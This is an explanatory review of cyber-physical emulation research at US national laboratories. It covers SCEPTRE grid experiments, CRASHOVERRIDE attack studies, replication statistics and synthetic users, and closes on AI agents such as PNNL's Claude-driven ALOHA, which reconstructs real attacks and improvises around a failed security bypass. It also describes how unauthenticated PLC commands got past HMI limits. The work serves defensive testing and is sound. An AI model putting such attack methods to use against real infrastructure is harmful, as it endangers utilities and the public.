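sudo ovs-vsctl add-port phenix eno2 tag=103
```

This puts port `eno2` on VLAN 103. The switch removes the VLAN tag from each packet it sends to the device, because most industrial devices can't read tagged packets.

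A real router needs only a network connection to join an emulation, but a real relay also has to measure voltages and currents. A SCEPTRE program called Siren sends the simulated values to a data acquisition device, which produces matching electrical signals at the real device's inputs. Siren also reads the device's outputs and returns them to the simulation.

Real devices limit how many runs can happen at once, as they did in Texas, and restarting the virtual machines doesn't undo changes to a PLC's memory. Sahakian and colleagues suggest rehosting, or running a manufacturer's own firmware on virtual hardware, as a possible compromise, but say it is still being researched.

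### The Day Valley blackout

Sahakian and colleagues demonstrate SCEPTRE with a fictional utility, the Day Valley Power Authority. Its grid is part of a standard test system with 300 buses, the junctions that connect lines, generators and customers. Four virtual RTUs control the breakers at four buses, and an operator monitors them through Ignition, a commercial HMI. An attacker's machine on the same network runs Kali Linux, which includes security testing tools.

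The utility's owners wanted to know whether a weakness in their Siemens S7-1200 PLC could cause a power cut. With its default settings, the PLC accepts commands in Siemens' own protocol without checking who sent them. The team could not test this with a generic device, so they wired in a real S7-1200 to control a generator and a breaker at one bus.

The attacker opened a breaker on a nearby line, set the generator's output to 50 megawatts and closed the breaker again. The grid kept working. The attacker then repeated the sequence at 100 megawatts, and the grid blacked out. The HMI would not have let an operator set the output that high, but the attacker bypassed this limit by sending commands straight to the PLC.

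That conclusion is sound because it depends on how the real PLC behaved. The blackout is less certain because Sahakian and colleagues tried only two power levels, don't explain why the grid failed at the higher one, and list no protective relays among the components. The public version of the model uses PyPower, according to Sandia National Laboratories, and PyPower calculates only steady states. If the demonstration also used PyPower, it can't show whether a real grid would have collapsed or whether its relays would have disconnected the generator first.

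Sahakian and colleagues chose a small model so that readers could reproduce it with little computing power, but not everyone has succeeded. In *NREL 1*, Dillard, Pow and Myers (2024) describe a student project to set up the model for the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. They tried it under Windows, in a virtual machine, on a computer with Kali Linux and on a handheld games console, but permission conflicts between phenix and minimega kept them from running it, so they never connected a PLC or tried an attack. Most of these were unusual platforms for server software, but the project suggests that newcomers should expect setup to take some work. Users also have to request some disk images from Sandia.

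### CRASHOVERRIDE on a synthetic Texas grid

The SECURE team used SCEPTRE for the last stage of its attack scenario, in which the CRASHOVERRIDE malware cuts off power. It can open circuit breakers automatically and keep reopening them when operators try to close them. Its configuration file specifies which devices to attack, whether to switch each breaker once or repeatedly, and how long to wait between switches.

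Pinar and colleagues simulated the power grid using a synthetic 2,000-bus model of Texas, built at Texas A&M. The matching control network has 150 utility control centres and 1,251 substations, but they emulated only a small part of it, with two control centres and 49 field devices. They give the number of emulated substations as nine in one place and 11 in another. Either way, the malware could reach less than 1 percent of the 1,251 substations.

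The team ran 800 attacks, varying the targets, the switching pattern and the interval. Each run had 30 seconds of normal operation and two minutes of attack, so the runs alone took about 33 hours of emulated time. SCORCH started each attack, collected the results and reset the model.

The measure of damage was loss of load, the demand for electricity that the grid fails to meet. It tended to rise with the number of devices attacked, but it varied widely between attacks on the same number, because some breakers matter far more than others. The average was therefore a poor guide to any single attack. The team also fitted a line to the most damaging attacks:

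L₉₅ = 440.18 + 27.10*n*

Here *n* is the number of devices attacked, and L₉₅ is the normalized loss of load that only 5 percent of attacks should exceed. Attacking eight devices instead of four raises L₉₅ by 20 percent, from about 549 to 657, so for a small attack the choice of targets matters more than doubling their number. The line applies only within the range of the data, since it would predict a loss of 440 with no attack.

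The team had disabled all the relays' protective functions to isolate the effect of the malware. In a real grid, relays would disconnect overloaded equipment. This could spread the power cut or contain it, so the study might have underestimated or overestimated the damage. The results are better for comparing attacks within the model than for predicting how much of Texas would lose power. Pinar and colleagues planned to restore the protections in later work.

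### Searching for the worst attack

A random sample of attacks can easily miss the worst one, and a capable attacker wouldn't choose targets at random. N-k analysis searches for the worst case directly. A grid has *N* components, and the attacker may disable *k* of them. The attacker wants to maximize the loss of load, knowing that the grid's operator will then adjust the remaining generators to minimize it:

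worst case = max over attacks (min over operator responses (loss of load))

Pinar and colleagues compared this method with 1,000 random attacks on a standard 118-bus grid. Some of the worst-case attacks did far more damage than any of the random ones. This is unsurprising, because there are about 175 million ways to choose five buses out of 118. Emulating all of them in sequence, at 150 seconds each, would take more than 800 years.

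The search is feasible because it uses simplified power-flow equations instead of an emulation. It is still slow for large grids, so the team also tried leaving out Ohm's law, which relates the flow on each line to the voltages at its ends. Without that constraint, the imaginary operator can route power more freely than a real one could, so the calculated loss is a lower bound on the worst case. The team found that this bound was often close to the result with Ohm's law included.

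Neither version includes frequency swings or a sequence of failures over time, so "worst case" means the worst case under the model's equations. Emulation can test whether a chosen attack does similar damage when real control software is involved.

The team extended the search to network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. In this model, an attacker must move from the authority that balances supply and demand to a utility's control centre, then to the substations. Breaking into each network uses part of the attacker's budget. The defender first decides where to add divisions, the attacker then finds the most damaging attack on the new layout, and the operator responds.

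In a small example with nine buses, an attacker who could break into five networks cut off the entire load of 315 megawatts. After the defender added eight divisions in the best places, the same attacker cut off 215 megawatts, because reaching each substation took more of the five break-ins.

Pinar and colleagues then applied the method to the part of the Texas network they had emulated. They ran 100 attacks on the original layout and 100 on the improved one, each time giving CRASHOVERRIDE the targets the calculation had identified as worst. The improved layout reduced the total loss of load.

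However, they only changed the list of devices that the malware attacked, and did not rebuild the emulated network with the new divisions and firewall rules. The experiment therefore supports the claim that losing the second set of devices does less harm, but it doesn't test whether the divisions would have kept an intruder away from the first set. A badly written firewall rule or a device without a password, as in the solar study, could defeat the design, and finding such mistakes would require an attacker who tries to cross the network.

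### Control-system testbeds at other laboratories

Other national laboratories rely more on physical equipment. Idaho National Laboratory has reproduced a real electrical substation for security testing and training. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) connects real-time grid simulators to relays, RTUs, meters and other devices from several manufacturers, according to PNNL's *High-Fidelity Testbed* (2025). *Cybersecurity Analysis and Evaluation At-Scale*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory), describes replicas of energy systems that combine digital simulators with megawatt-sized hardware.

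Tests on a mixture of real devices can reveal faults in particular products that SCEPTRE's generic devices would not reproduce. With megawatt-sized hardware, researchers can also observe how equipment physically responds to a bad command instead of relying on a solver's equations, but an attack that damages the equipment ends the experiment. SCEPTRE is better suited to trying many network designs or attacks, and researchers can add a real device when the result depends on how that device behaves.

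The two approaches also share tools. A report from NREL, as the laboratory was then known, lists minimega among the core components of its emulation platform. Sahakian and colleagues name testbeds at Argonne and Pacific Northwest and one run by the US Army as the closest to SCEPTRE in purpose. SCEPTRE is open source, but they say the other testbeds are hard for outsiders to use or evaluate because of government-only or commercial licences.

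## Repeated runs of a grid emulation

The 800 CRASHOVERRIDE attacks were an unusually large study for SCEPTRE. According to Thorpe, Coffey and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, researchers have mostly used emulations for training exercises and one-off experiments, and more recently for studies with up to a few dozen runs. Statistical studies often need hundreds or thousands of runs, which emulations seldom reach because they run in real time. At an hour per run, 1,000 runs in sequence take nearly six weeks.

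*DRE* is the final report of Designing for Resilience through Emulation, a three-year Sandia project to make such studies practical for emulated control systems. SECURE had made progress on the methods but had not produced a general tool for applying them with SCEPTRE or minimega, so the DRE team set out to build one.

In an earlier project, described in *ADROC*, Thorpe, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid long series of runs by screening attacks with mathematical models that take little compute and emulating only the attacks of most concern. This reduces the number of attacks to emulate, but each one still needs repeated runs.

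### Connecting Dakota to SCEPTRE

Dakota is a Sandia statistics package that chooses the settings for a series of runs and analyses the results. Engineers mostly use it with physics simulations, but it had already been used with emulations when Swiler, Stickland and Tarman (2019), in *Design of Experiments for Cyber Experimentation*, connected it to FIREWHEEL. They studied an attack that tricks a name server into flooding a victim with large replies, and ran all 120 combinations of the server's link speed, processor cores, memory and logging in 12 hours. Logging was on in half the runs, so they could estimate its average effect without repeating any combination. Without repeats, however, they could not directly measure how much identical runs differ.

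The DRE team added RevRun, a program that scores how well a system withstands an attack. *Cyber Resilience Analysis of SCADA Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (2020) introduced it as a way to extract data from SCEPTRE experiments and calculate these scores automatically. RevRun compares each run with a baseline run and scores it from 0 (most harmful attacks) to 1 (least harmful).

One run of the combined system has four steps:

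1. Dakota chooses a value for each setting under study.
2. A driver program writes these values into RevRun's configuration. The user has to write the part that puts each value in the right place.
3. RevRun runs the SCEPTRE experiment, collects the data and calculates the score.
4. The driver returns the score to Dakota.

### A worm and a heatmap without a pattern

For the first study, the team modelled a shipping port's refuelling station connected to the local power grid. A worm starts in the corporate network, gets through a firewall to a workstation in the SCADA network and disrupts the connection to the power system. The team ran the worm with CALDERA, MITRE's software for imitating attackers, and varied the beacon rate, which determines how often infected machines contact the attacker's server, and the jitter, which adds time between the steps of the attack. Each run lasted an hour.

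The team plotted the scores on a heatmap, with one setting on each axis and colour showing the score. They expected the colours to change steadily across the map, but found little or no relationship between the settings and the score. They had assumed the model was deterministic, meaning the same settings would always produce the same result.

Most of the variation came from the time the worm took to reach its target. The worm spread through the network in an unpredictable order, and it could infect the same machine repeatedly until the copies of CALDERA's agent used up the memory. Together, these effects mattered much more than the beacon rate and jitter.

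The heatmap therefore doesn't show that the two settings are unimportant. Suppose identical runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, and two settings differ in their average score by δ. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 16 (σ/δ)²

replicates of each. If the difference is half the standard deviation, that is 64 replicates per setting, or 128 hours of emulation to compare just two settings.

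Thorpe and colleagues now recommend starting with a noise study, in which researchers repeat identical runs to see how much the results vary. They suggest beginning with the simplest version of the model and adding one layer at a time, so that any new variation must come from the latest addition. The study is also worth repeating at several settings, because the noise may differ between them.

How researchers should handle the noise depends on its source. They should fix errors in the model and may want to remove variation that comes only from the emulation's infrastructure. But if the real system would vary in the same way, removing that variation makes the model less realistic. The worm's repeated infections could be a flaw in CALDERA, but they could also be realistic, since the Morris worm overloaded real computers in much the same way.

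### Identical attacks with different outcomes

For the second study, the team switched to HARMONIE, a SCEPTRE model of a nine-bus grid with three regions, each with its own generator and customers. A physical disruption removes one generator and cuts the lines between two regions, which leaves too little power for everyone. The control system responds by ordering two regions to shed load, meaning disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. Meanwhile, an attacker floods the network with traffic to stop the order from arriving. If the attack succeeds, all three regions lose power.

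This time the team began with a noise study of 160 runs, 16 for each of ten scenarios. One scenario had no disruption, one had only the physical disruption and one had only the flood. The other seven combined the two, with different start times and durations for the flood. Even with identical timing, the flood blocked the order in some runs but not in others. After consulting HARMONIE's developers, the team decided to measure this variation instead of removing it.

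They also made spot checks of five to ten runs at selected settings and found several bugs, including attack code that was fragile when the timing changed. The early runs also revealed a problem with the score, which combined the effects of the flood and the physical disruption because the baseline was an undisturbed grid. The team changed the baseline to a grid with only the physical disruption so that the score would measure the harm the flood added.

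When the team plotted scores against the flood's start time and duration, the surface had isolated spikes. Each spike could be a real jump in the grid's behaviour or a single failed run. Failure was plausible because several runs in each batch had to be repeated. The team could not tell which it was from one run per setting, so it ran 40 replicates at each of 36 combinations of start time and duration, or 1,440 runs. At 20 minutes each, these would take 20 days in sequence.

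The team doesn't report how many of the spikes turned out to be failed runs. The replicated data did show an abrupt change between high and low scores, which is plausible for this attack because the order either arrives in time or doesn't.

### Surrogates fitted to three replicates

The team wanted the data to build a surrogate, a mathematical model that needs little computing and predicts the score for settings nobody has emulated. SECURE's multifidelity method used a fast model to correct the emulation's average, whereas a surrogate replaces the emulation once there is enough data to fit it. But the team had trouble processing that much data, so it used only three replicates per setting, or 108 of the 1,440 runs, for its first surrogates. It fitted each surrogate to three-quarters of the data and tested it on the rest.

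The best of these surrogates used kriging, also known as Gaussian process regression. Kriging assumes that similar settings produce similar results, and it estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It also has to decide how much of the difference between two results is real and how much is noise. Let *a* be the typical size of real differences between settings, *s* the standard deviation between replicates and *n* the number of replicates at one setting. If no other setting is close enough to provide information, then, measured from the overall average,

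prediction = observed average × a² / (a² + s²/n)

If the software treats *s* as zero, the prediction exactly equals the observed average, including its noise. If *s* equals *a*, a single run should get a weight of 50 percent, and the average of 40 replicates should get 98 percent.

With one run per setting, the software cannot measure *s* directly. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Cyber-Physical PWR Experiments*, McKenzie, Tarman and Lamb (2020) demonstrated the danger by adding random noise to a known curve and fitting a standard kriging model to ten of the resulting points. The model followed the noise and greatly understated its uncertainty, especially near those points.

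McKenzie and colleagues then built a surrogate for a minimega model of a nuclear reactor's pressure controls, in which an attacker sends false values to the heater, the sprayer or both. The surrogate estimated the chance that a pressure difference would exceed a safety threshold. The 250 emulation runs used to build it took at least seven minutes each, while each prediction took less than 0.7 seconds. They used a form of kriging that allows for noise, but some overfitting remained. Sprayer values above about 40 usually pushed the pressure difference past the threshold, but the estimated probability dipped at values where a run happened to stay below it. Repeating the runs at those values could have shown whether the dips were real.

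The DRE study ran three replicates per setting, which is better than one but still leaves a great deal of noise. Its scores could take only four values, 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which probably represented the share of the three runs in which the load-shedding order arrived in time. If the order has an even chance of arriving in time at a given setting, all three runs will agree a quarter of the time, making the setting look either perfectly safe or certain to fail. Two neighbouring settings with the same even chance will receive different scores 69 percent of the time, and a surrogate could wrongly fit the difference as an effect of the timing.

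Part of the cliff could therefore be an artifact of having so few replicates. If the chance of success fell gradually from 90 to 10 percent across several settings, three-run scores could still jump from 1 to 0 between two neighbours. If the cliff is real, kriging tends to smooth it out, and extra replicates at the same 36 settings would not show exactly where it lies. To locate it, the team would need more settings near the edge or a surrogate designed for sudden jumps.

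Noise also makes the test of a surrogate unreliable. A perfect surrogate would predict 0.5 for a setting with an even chance, but the score from three runs would always differ from 0.5 by at least 0.17. All the surrogates performed poorly on the three-run data, and the test can't separate their errors from noise in the test scores.

A later data set covered more settings but had fewer runs in total, and about seven settings had only one or two replicates. KPLS, a method related to kriging, seemed to fit these data reasonably well, but its 99 percent confidence intervals were very wide. The scores now took more than four values. If each score was the share of runs that succeeded, settings with two replicates would add the value ½ without making the data any more precise.

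The number of replicates needed varies between models. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) found that five were enough to estimate average behaviour in an agent-based simulation, after checking the variation at 200 settings. If an event has a 50% chance of occurring, the standard error of its estimated probability is 22 percentage points with five replicates and 8 with 40.

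*Replication or exploration?* (2017) argues that it is also inefficient to give every setting the same number of replicates when some are noisier than others. In HARMONIE, a flood that starts after the order has arrived can't block it, so a few runs would be enough to check the settings with late floods. The team could then use most of its runs near the cliff, where the outcome is least certain.

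Running too few replicates is especially misleading when researchers use the scores to choose a defence. The DRE team wrote a prototype program that picks the option with the highest resilience score. If 36 options each had a 50% chance of succeeding in any replicate, about four or five would succeed in all three by luck alone, and the program would pick one of them. Running more replicates of the leading options would reveal most of those that had scored well by luck.

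### Running experiments on several servers

At the start of the project, RevRun could run only one experiment at a time. The team then used Parsl, an open-source library for parallel computing, to distribute experiments among several servers. RevRun now sends each experiment's files to a free server, runs the experiment there and copies the results back. Thorpe and colleagues don't give a speed-up factor. With ten servers, the emulation stage could run at most ten times faster, which would reduce 20 days of runs to two.

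Each server still runs only one experiment, because RevRun's data collection is designed for a single active minimega namespace. This prevents experiments from competing for a processor, but it can waste capacity. SECURE ran ten copies of its port scan experiment on one server without a visible effect on the results.

RevRun also repeats failed experiments automatically. If the attack caused the failure, repeating the run can bias the results in the same way as discarding overloaded runs, so researchers should record every failed run and its cause.

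### Unfinished work

Parsl no longer fully supports clusters that lack a resource manager, like the team's, so RevRun depends on an old version of Parsl and will eventually need to replace it. With more runs, some of the delay has also moved to data processing, which the team hopes to make parallel too. They also want users to be able to add their own data collection tools. The worm study needed a separate tool to record CALDERA's beacons because RevRun's usual network recorder had no built-in support for them and discarded packets it couldn't interpret.

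The team ran out of time to validate the surrogates fully by answering the same question with a surrogate and with the emulation, then comparing the results. They also used their knowledge of the attack to choose data and scores that were easier to fit, so a user with an unfamiliar model could expect more difficulty. They leave open which kinds of surrogate can handle sudden jumps and whether researchers can tell in advance that a system is too irregular for a surrogate to work.

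## Synthetic users and background traffic

Most of the emulated networks described so far had many computers but little user activity. When a network has no background traffic, every packet comes from the intruder, so a detector can't raise false alarms. But the intruder also has less to exploit, because no user has logged in and left a password in a computer's memory, the mailboxes and shared folders are empty, and nobody will open an infected attachment.

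Cyber ranges are closed networks used for security training and for testing security tools. They usually have no Internet connection, so their operators have to create all the background activity themselves (Braje, *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges*, 2016). Operators can replay recorded packets, generate traffic from a statistical model, or add synthetic users, which are programs that operate a computer as a person would.

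### Replayed packets and statistical models

Replay tools take traffic recorded on a real network, change the addresses to fit the emulated network, and resend the packets with the original gaps between them. *Replay of Malicious Traffic in Network Testbeds* (Hussain, Pradkin and Heidemann) compares replays of real Internet attacks with artificial attacks that sent data at a constant rate. The replays kept fine timing details that the constant-rate attacks could lack.

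A recording can't react to anything, however. Real senders slow down when a link is congested, but a simple replay keeps the same speed. An intruder could read the replayed packets but could not break into the computers that sent them, because those computers exist only in the recording.

A statistical model generates traffic from probabilities instead of replaying a recording. *Self-Configuring Network Traffic Generation*, by Sommers and Barford, describes Harpoon, which generates flows, each consisting of the packets in one exchange between two programs. Harpoon matches the sizes, timing and addresses of measured flows without copying any particular one, so an experimenter can run it for longer than the measurements lasted. The Poisson model in SECURE's malware study was much simpler. Few researchers model traffic in as much detail as Harpoon does. Adeleke (2020) surveyed over 7,000 networking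 papers and found that most projects used only generators that send traffic at a constant or maximum rate.

Even traffic with the right sizes and timing can have the wrong pattern of contacts. Pinar and colleagues describe work with Georgia Tech on graphs that show who contacts whom over time. One part of the work generates graphs with a chosen k-core structure. The k-core is what remains after repeatedly removing everyone with fewer than *k* contacts, so it shows how tightly connected the centre of a network is. The other part uses data to model how often the same pair make contact again and how that frequency changes, then generates new graphs with similar patterns.

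Repeated contacts matter when testing a detector that raises an alarm the first time a workstation connects to a server. An accountant uses the same few servers every day, so an intruder's connection from the accountant's computer to an engineering server stands out. If a traffic generator instead picks one of 50 servers at random each time, the workstation will have contacted all 50 after about 225 connections on average, and the intruder's connection will no longer look new. The Georgia Tech method could avoid this error, but the team left applying it to computer network traffic for future work.

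### protonuke

minimega's own traffic generator, protonuke, uses a very simple statistical model. It needs one command on each machine. In the minimega example from earlier, these two commands would make the server offer web pages and accept mail, and make the client use both:

```
protonuke -serve -http -smtp
protonuke -http -smtp 10.2.0.2
```

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Module 42*, the client picks a host at random from its list for each exchange. For web traffic, it downloads a page with its images and scripts, then adds the page's links to those it may visit next. For mail, it sends a message from a built-in collection in several languages or from a file the experimenter supplies. It can also open remote logins and send small pieces of data to imitate typing, or join chat rooms where clients exchange random sentences made from Latin filler text.

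The gaps between exchanges follow a normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation the experimenter can set. This makes the traffic very regular. With a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 20, a client usually makes 57 to 63 exchanges an hour, day and night, whereas a person might make several hundred in one hour and none in the next.

The servers contain little for an intruder to find. The mail server, for example, accepts messages but doesn't pass them on, so no inbox fills up. Its status messages also contain wording unique to protonuke, which helps experimenters check what they are connected to but would also let an intruder identify the server. These limits mattered little for Searchlight's traffic mixes, because the systems under test handled traffic and did not search the servers for data.

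Another minimega tool, vncdrone, imitates a real user more closely. According to Sandia National Laboratories, it replays a recording of someone's keyboard and mouse input on every virtual machine with a matching disk image. Real programs respond to the clicks, but the recording doesn't adapt, so if a window opens in a different place, the next click misses it.

### LARIAT and GHOSTS

LARIAT, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and GHOSTS, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are two well-known systems that give synthetic users more ability to respond. Both institutions are research centres funded by the Department of Defense, not Energy Department laboratories like Sandia.

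LARIAT controls ordinary office programs, mail clients and browsers. It sends commands directly to programs that allow this and receives feedback from them. For other programs, its K0ALA component uses image recognition to find the right button or text box on the virtual machine's screen, then sends mouse movements and keystrokes. K0ALA runs outside the virtual machine, so an intruder who takes over the machine won't find a control program there, as they could on one running minimega's miniccc.

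A separate modelling language combines small actions into larger ones. A synthetic analyst might search the web for facts on a topic and put them into a Word document. If the company's mail server is down, a user can send the message by webmail instead. Since Gmail isn't available on a closed network, Lincoln Laboratory substituted Zimbra, an open-source mail system. It also copied pages from tens of thousands of websites for the users to browse.

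Braje points out that a real browser also produces the secondary traffic of human browsing, such as looking up a website's address. Synthetic users can click on malicious links and download infected files, and their computers are real targets from which an attack can spread. But each user needs a complete operating system, so the same hardware supports a smaller network.

That overhead is especially high for the dense emulations described earlier. MegaWin's density depended on machines that were nearly identical and did very little. Synthetic users open different documents and keep the processors busy, which removes both advantages. If each desktop needs 4 GB of memory, 1,000 of them take up eight of the 512 GB servers that Sandia recommends.

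*GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) describes GHOSTS, a system whose synthetic users browse the web, run commands, email each other and create office documents. Each has a role and a "knowledge horizon", meaning what that person could plausibly know at a given point in the exercise. The developers made GHOSTS control the installed browser, although generating web requests directly would have been easier, because they expected skilled players to notice any shortcut.

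In one exercise for military cyber teams, GHOSTS ran 100 synthetic users, who carried out 1.65 million operations. They logged 34,579 user-hours in total, so they probably ran around the clock for about two weeks, averaging roughly 1,150 operations each per day. The control software exchanged 3.7 million messages with them, more than two for every operation. Such regular control traffic could reveal which users are synthetic, so an experimenter should keep it off the emulated network.

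The Energy Department has at least one system of its own, Data Driven User Emulation, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed. It uses machine learning to imitate what real users do across all their open programs during a day, and can then produce any number of test users for a particular network.

### False alarms from 1,000 synthetic users

Suppose an intruder's actions set off 10 alarms a day, and the detector also raises a false alarm for one in every 10,000 harmless actions. If each synthetic user carries out 1,000 actions a day, slightly fewer than in the GHOSTS exercise, then *N* users cause *N*/10 false alarms, and

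share of alarms that are false = (*N*/10) / (*N*/10 + 10)

| Synthetic users | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 percent |
| 10 | 1 | 9 percent |
| 100 | 10 | 50 percent |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91 percent |

The same detector still catches everything it caught before. On the empty network, a defender with time to investigate only ten alarms a day would have checked every alarm the intruder triggered. But with 1,000 users, ten alarms picked at random would include fewer than one of the intruder's on average, and there is a 37 percent chance they would include none.

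The share of alarms that are false depends as much on the error rate as on the number of users. At one false alarm per 100,000 actions, 1,000 users would bring that share to only 50 percent. If the users only fetched simple generated pages that never resemble an attack, it would stay at zero regardless of their number. A researcher who adds users to make detection realistic therefore has to check that their activity triggers false alarms about as often as real activity does.

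### How researchers have measured realism

After three exercises, the GHOSTS team asked participants to rate realism from 1 to 5, and Updyke and colleagues report that the scores were high. This is weak evidence because only 22 of the 62 participants responded, the question covered the whole exercise rather than just the synthetic users, and there was no comparison exercise without GHOSTS. The team had also reduced the synthetic users' activity after the first week, partly in response to comments from participants and observers, so the activity level was a matter of judgement too.

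*PHASE* (Lamp, Hiser and colleagues, 2025) measured realism from network records instead. The researchers logged connections at an academic institution over three terms, keeping details such as duration and number of bytes but not the content. They then trained neural networks to distinguish the laptops and desktops that people used from printers, thermostats, servers and other automated devices. Each model classified devices from a day of minute-by-minute activity and was correct in 94 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the term.

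Lamp's team next ran MITRE's synthetic user for CALDERA on 14 virtual machines. By default, the synthetic user opens a terminal, types commands and browses the web at random intervals. Its average scores were between 0.24 and 0.31 on a scale from 0 (not human) to 1 (human). Scores from all three neural networks rose when the team made each user stop for an hour after a random number of tasks, as if for a meeting or a break. This change would be easy to make in other systems.

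The script may be only part of the reason for the low scores. The virtual machines ran Ubuntu Server, and servers and some virtual machines were labelled as non-human in the training data. The neural networks' scores may therefore have reflected the operating system's own traffic as well as the script's unnatural behaviour. Having a real person use one of the same virtual machines for a few days would have helped to separate the two effects.

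Another test of background traffic is whether a detector trained on it still works when the traffic changes. In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) emulated an office with five synthetic users and two computers that an attacker already controlled. They trained neural networks to recognize the attack and scored them by F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1 (perfect). The detectors scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on the kind of traffic they had been trained on.

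In one version of the office, the browsers repeatedly tried and failed to look up an outside address for sending usage data. These failed lookups made up about 216,000 of the 238,000 flows. This version and the original each contained roughly 2,700 malicious flows, but Hürten and colleagues report that detection collapsed when a detector was given traffic with a different mix of protocols. Real programs can thus produce unrealistic traffic on a closed network, because they try to reach Internet services that the network lacks.

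These measures test different things. A synthetic user could get a perfect score from Lamp's neural networks even if the emails in its inbox made no sense, and a user with convincing emails could still browse in a mechanical way.

### Users driven by language models

Language models could fill those inboxes. In 2021, Dey, Costé and colleagues were already using text-generation models to write conversations and documents for synthetic users at Airbus (*Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range*). A current model could also decide what a user does next, or reply sensibly to a phishing email that nobody had planned for.

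Cyber ranges have been slow to adopt generative AI for directing synthetic users. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) notes that the latest version of GHOSTS has this capability, but the paper's own testbed uses scripted emails between five defined roles, including an office worker and a plant operator who fall victim to the attack. The user simulator in *ACTING* (2026), a platform that links several cyber ranges, also follows a timed list of actions, though trainers can change the list during an exercise.

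Research on consumer websites has gone further. In *SimTrace* (2026), a language model operates a copy of an online shop, guided by anonymized records of real customers' behavior. The same approach might work on a copy of a company's internal website. Guidance from real records seems important. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared how the interests of real and synthetic users changed over three months. The average drift was 0.63 for real users, whose interests shifted smoothly, and 0.17 for synthetic users, whose interests stayed fixed and then changed abruptly. The two groups came from different data sets, which could explain part of the gap.

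A language model can also write traffic records directly, without a network. In *Knowledge-to-Data* (2026), detectors trained only on such records reached F1 scores of up to 0.956 on a standard set of real traffic. Training a detector this way takes few resources, but it doesn't provide a network for an intruder to attack.

Language-model users behave differently each time, which is their main drawback for repeated experiments. If a synthetic employee mentions a password in an email during one run but not the next, the intruder's success may depend on that email. This variation adds to the noise that made the worm study so hard to interpret. Researchers could limit it by generating the mail and documents once and starting every run with the same files. That would also save computing, since choosing every action for 1,000 users who each take 1,000 actions a day would require a million model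 calls a day.

### Traffic for one question or for many

The SECURE team tailored its background traffic to the question it was studying. Pinar and colleagues argue that this can be more effective and efficient than simulating users realistically, and their malware study supports them. False alarms in that study depended mainly on the amount of ordinary traffic and the fraction of it that matched the malware signature, so a simple generator was enough. Simulating a thousand realistic office workers would have taken far more resources and made those two quantities harder to control.

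They also see merit in general-purpose traffic as a starting point that researchers can adapt. Building it once saves work on later studies, and two teams that use the same synthetic users can compare their results more easily. General-purpose traffic is also safer when nobody knows in advance which details will matter. For example, an AI intrusion agent might read old emails, reuse a logged-in administrator's password or wait until the office is busy, and traffic designed to test a port-scan detector would not let it do any of these things.

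General-purpose traffic is still only one mix of activity, and the collapse of Hürten's detectors shows how much can depend on the mix. Researchers who use it should treat the number of users, their working hours and the programs they run as experimental inputs, and vary them. A few runs with the synthetic users switched off would show whether they affect the result enough to justify the extra servers.

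## AI agents tested on emulated and live networks

The attackers in Sandia's experiments followed a script, a configuration file or a table of probabilities. Other groups have since put AI agents on test networks, some to attack and some to defend. Most of the attacking agents are language models such as Claude, which can plan a break-in on a network they have never seen. Most of the defending agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program practises a task many times, receives a score after each step and gradually favours the actions that score well.

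### Pacific Northwest's ALOHA

After a cyberattack on one organization, others often receive only a written account. Testing whether their defences would stop the same attack requires reconstructing it. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), this can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. PNNL's ALOHA uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic, for most of this work.

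A person describes the attack in plain English. Claude works out the steps and runs them through Caldera, the MITRE software that the DRE team used for its worm. If a step fails, ALOHA looks for a fix by itself. The attack runs against the target system in an isolated, offline environment. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) reports that an analyst can change the defensive tools and replay the attack until satisfied with the outcome.

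PNNL tried ALOHA on a simulated water treatment plant at the Control Environment Laboratory Resource, which it helps run for the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The attack had more than 100 steps, and the exercise took three hours. Kristopher Willis, one of ALOHA's developers, said in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* that turning the leaked manual of the Conti ransomware group into working attacks once took a person 20 to 30 days and now takes ALOHA about an hour.

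The savings are large enough that a careful comparison would probably still show them, but PNNL hasn't published one. The figures are the developers' own estimates, and they don't include a success rate over repeated runs or the time a person needs to check that the rebuilt attack matches the original.

That check is important because ALOHA improvises. In one run, a prepared tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known technique. The attack reached its goal, but by a route the original attacker may not have used. If ALOHA also changes its route after the defenders change their defences, the defenders can't tell which change altered the result. They would need to replay the recorded steps exactly, or run ALOHA several times against each version of the defences.

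IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* describes a much smaller demonstration, involving one test machine and a request for its network address. Loc Truong, who leads the project, said in the article that future models might refuse to help with attacks, even approved ones. The team also had to keep criminals from using ALOHA and had not decided whether to make it open source. Because the written description of the attack supplies most of the plan, ALOHA's results are better evidence that Claude can carry out a known attack than that it can devise one.

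### Work at Livermore and Sandia

In July 2026 the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, CESER (2026), announced Stormbreaker, a testbed it developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Researchers can use it to evaluate language models and AI agents in power systems, as defenders or attackers. They can change one component at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the network, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario harder until the model fails. The announcement gives no results.

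The same office funds four Sandia-led projects on protecting energy infrastructure from AI-enabled threats, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*. The projects are meant to develop new defensive technology rather than measure how well AI agents break in. The clearest published case of an AI agent working on a Sandia emulation comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

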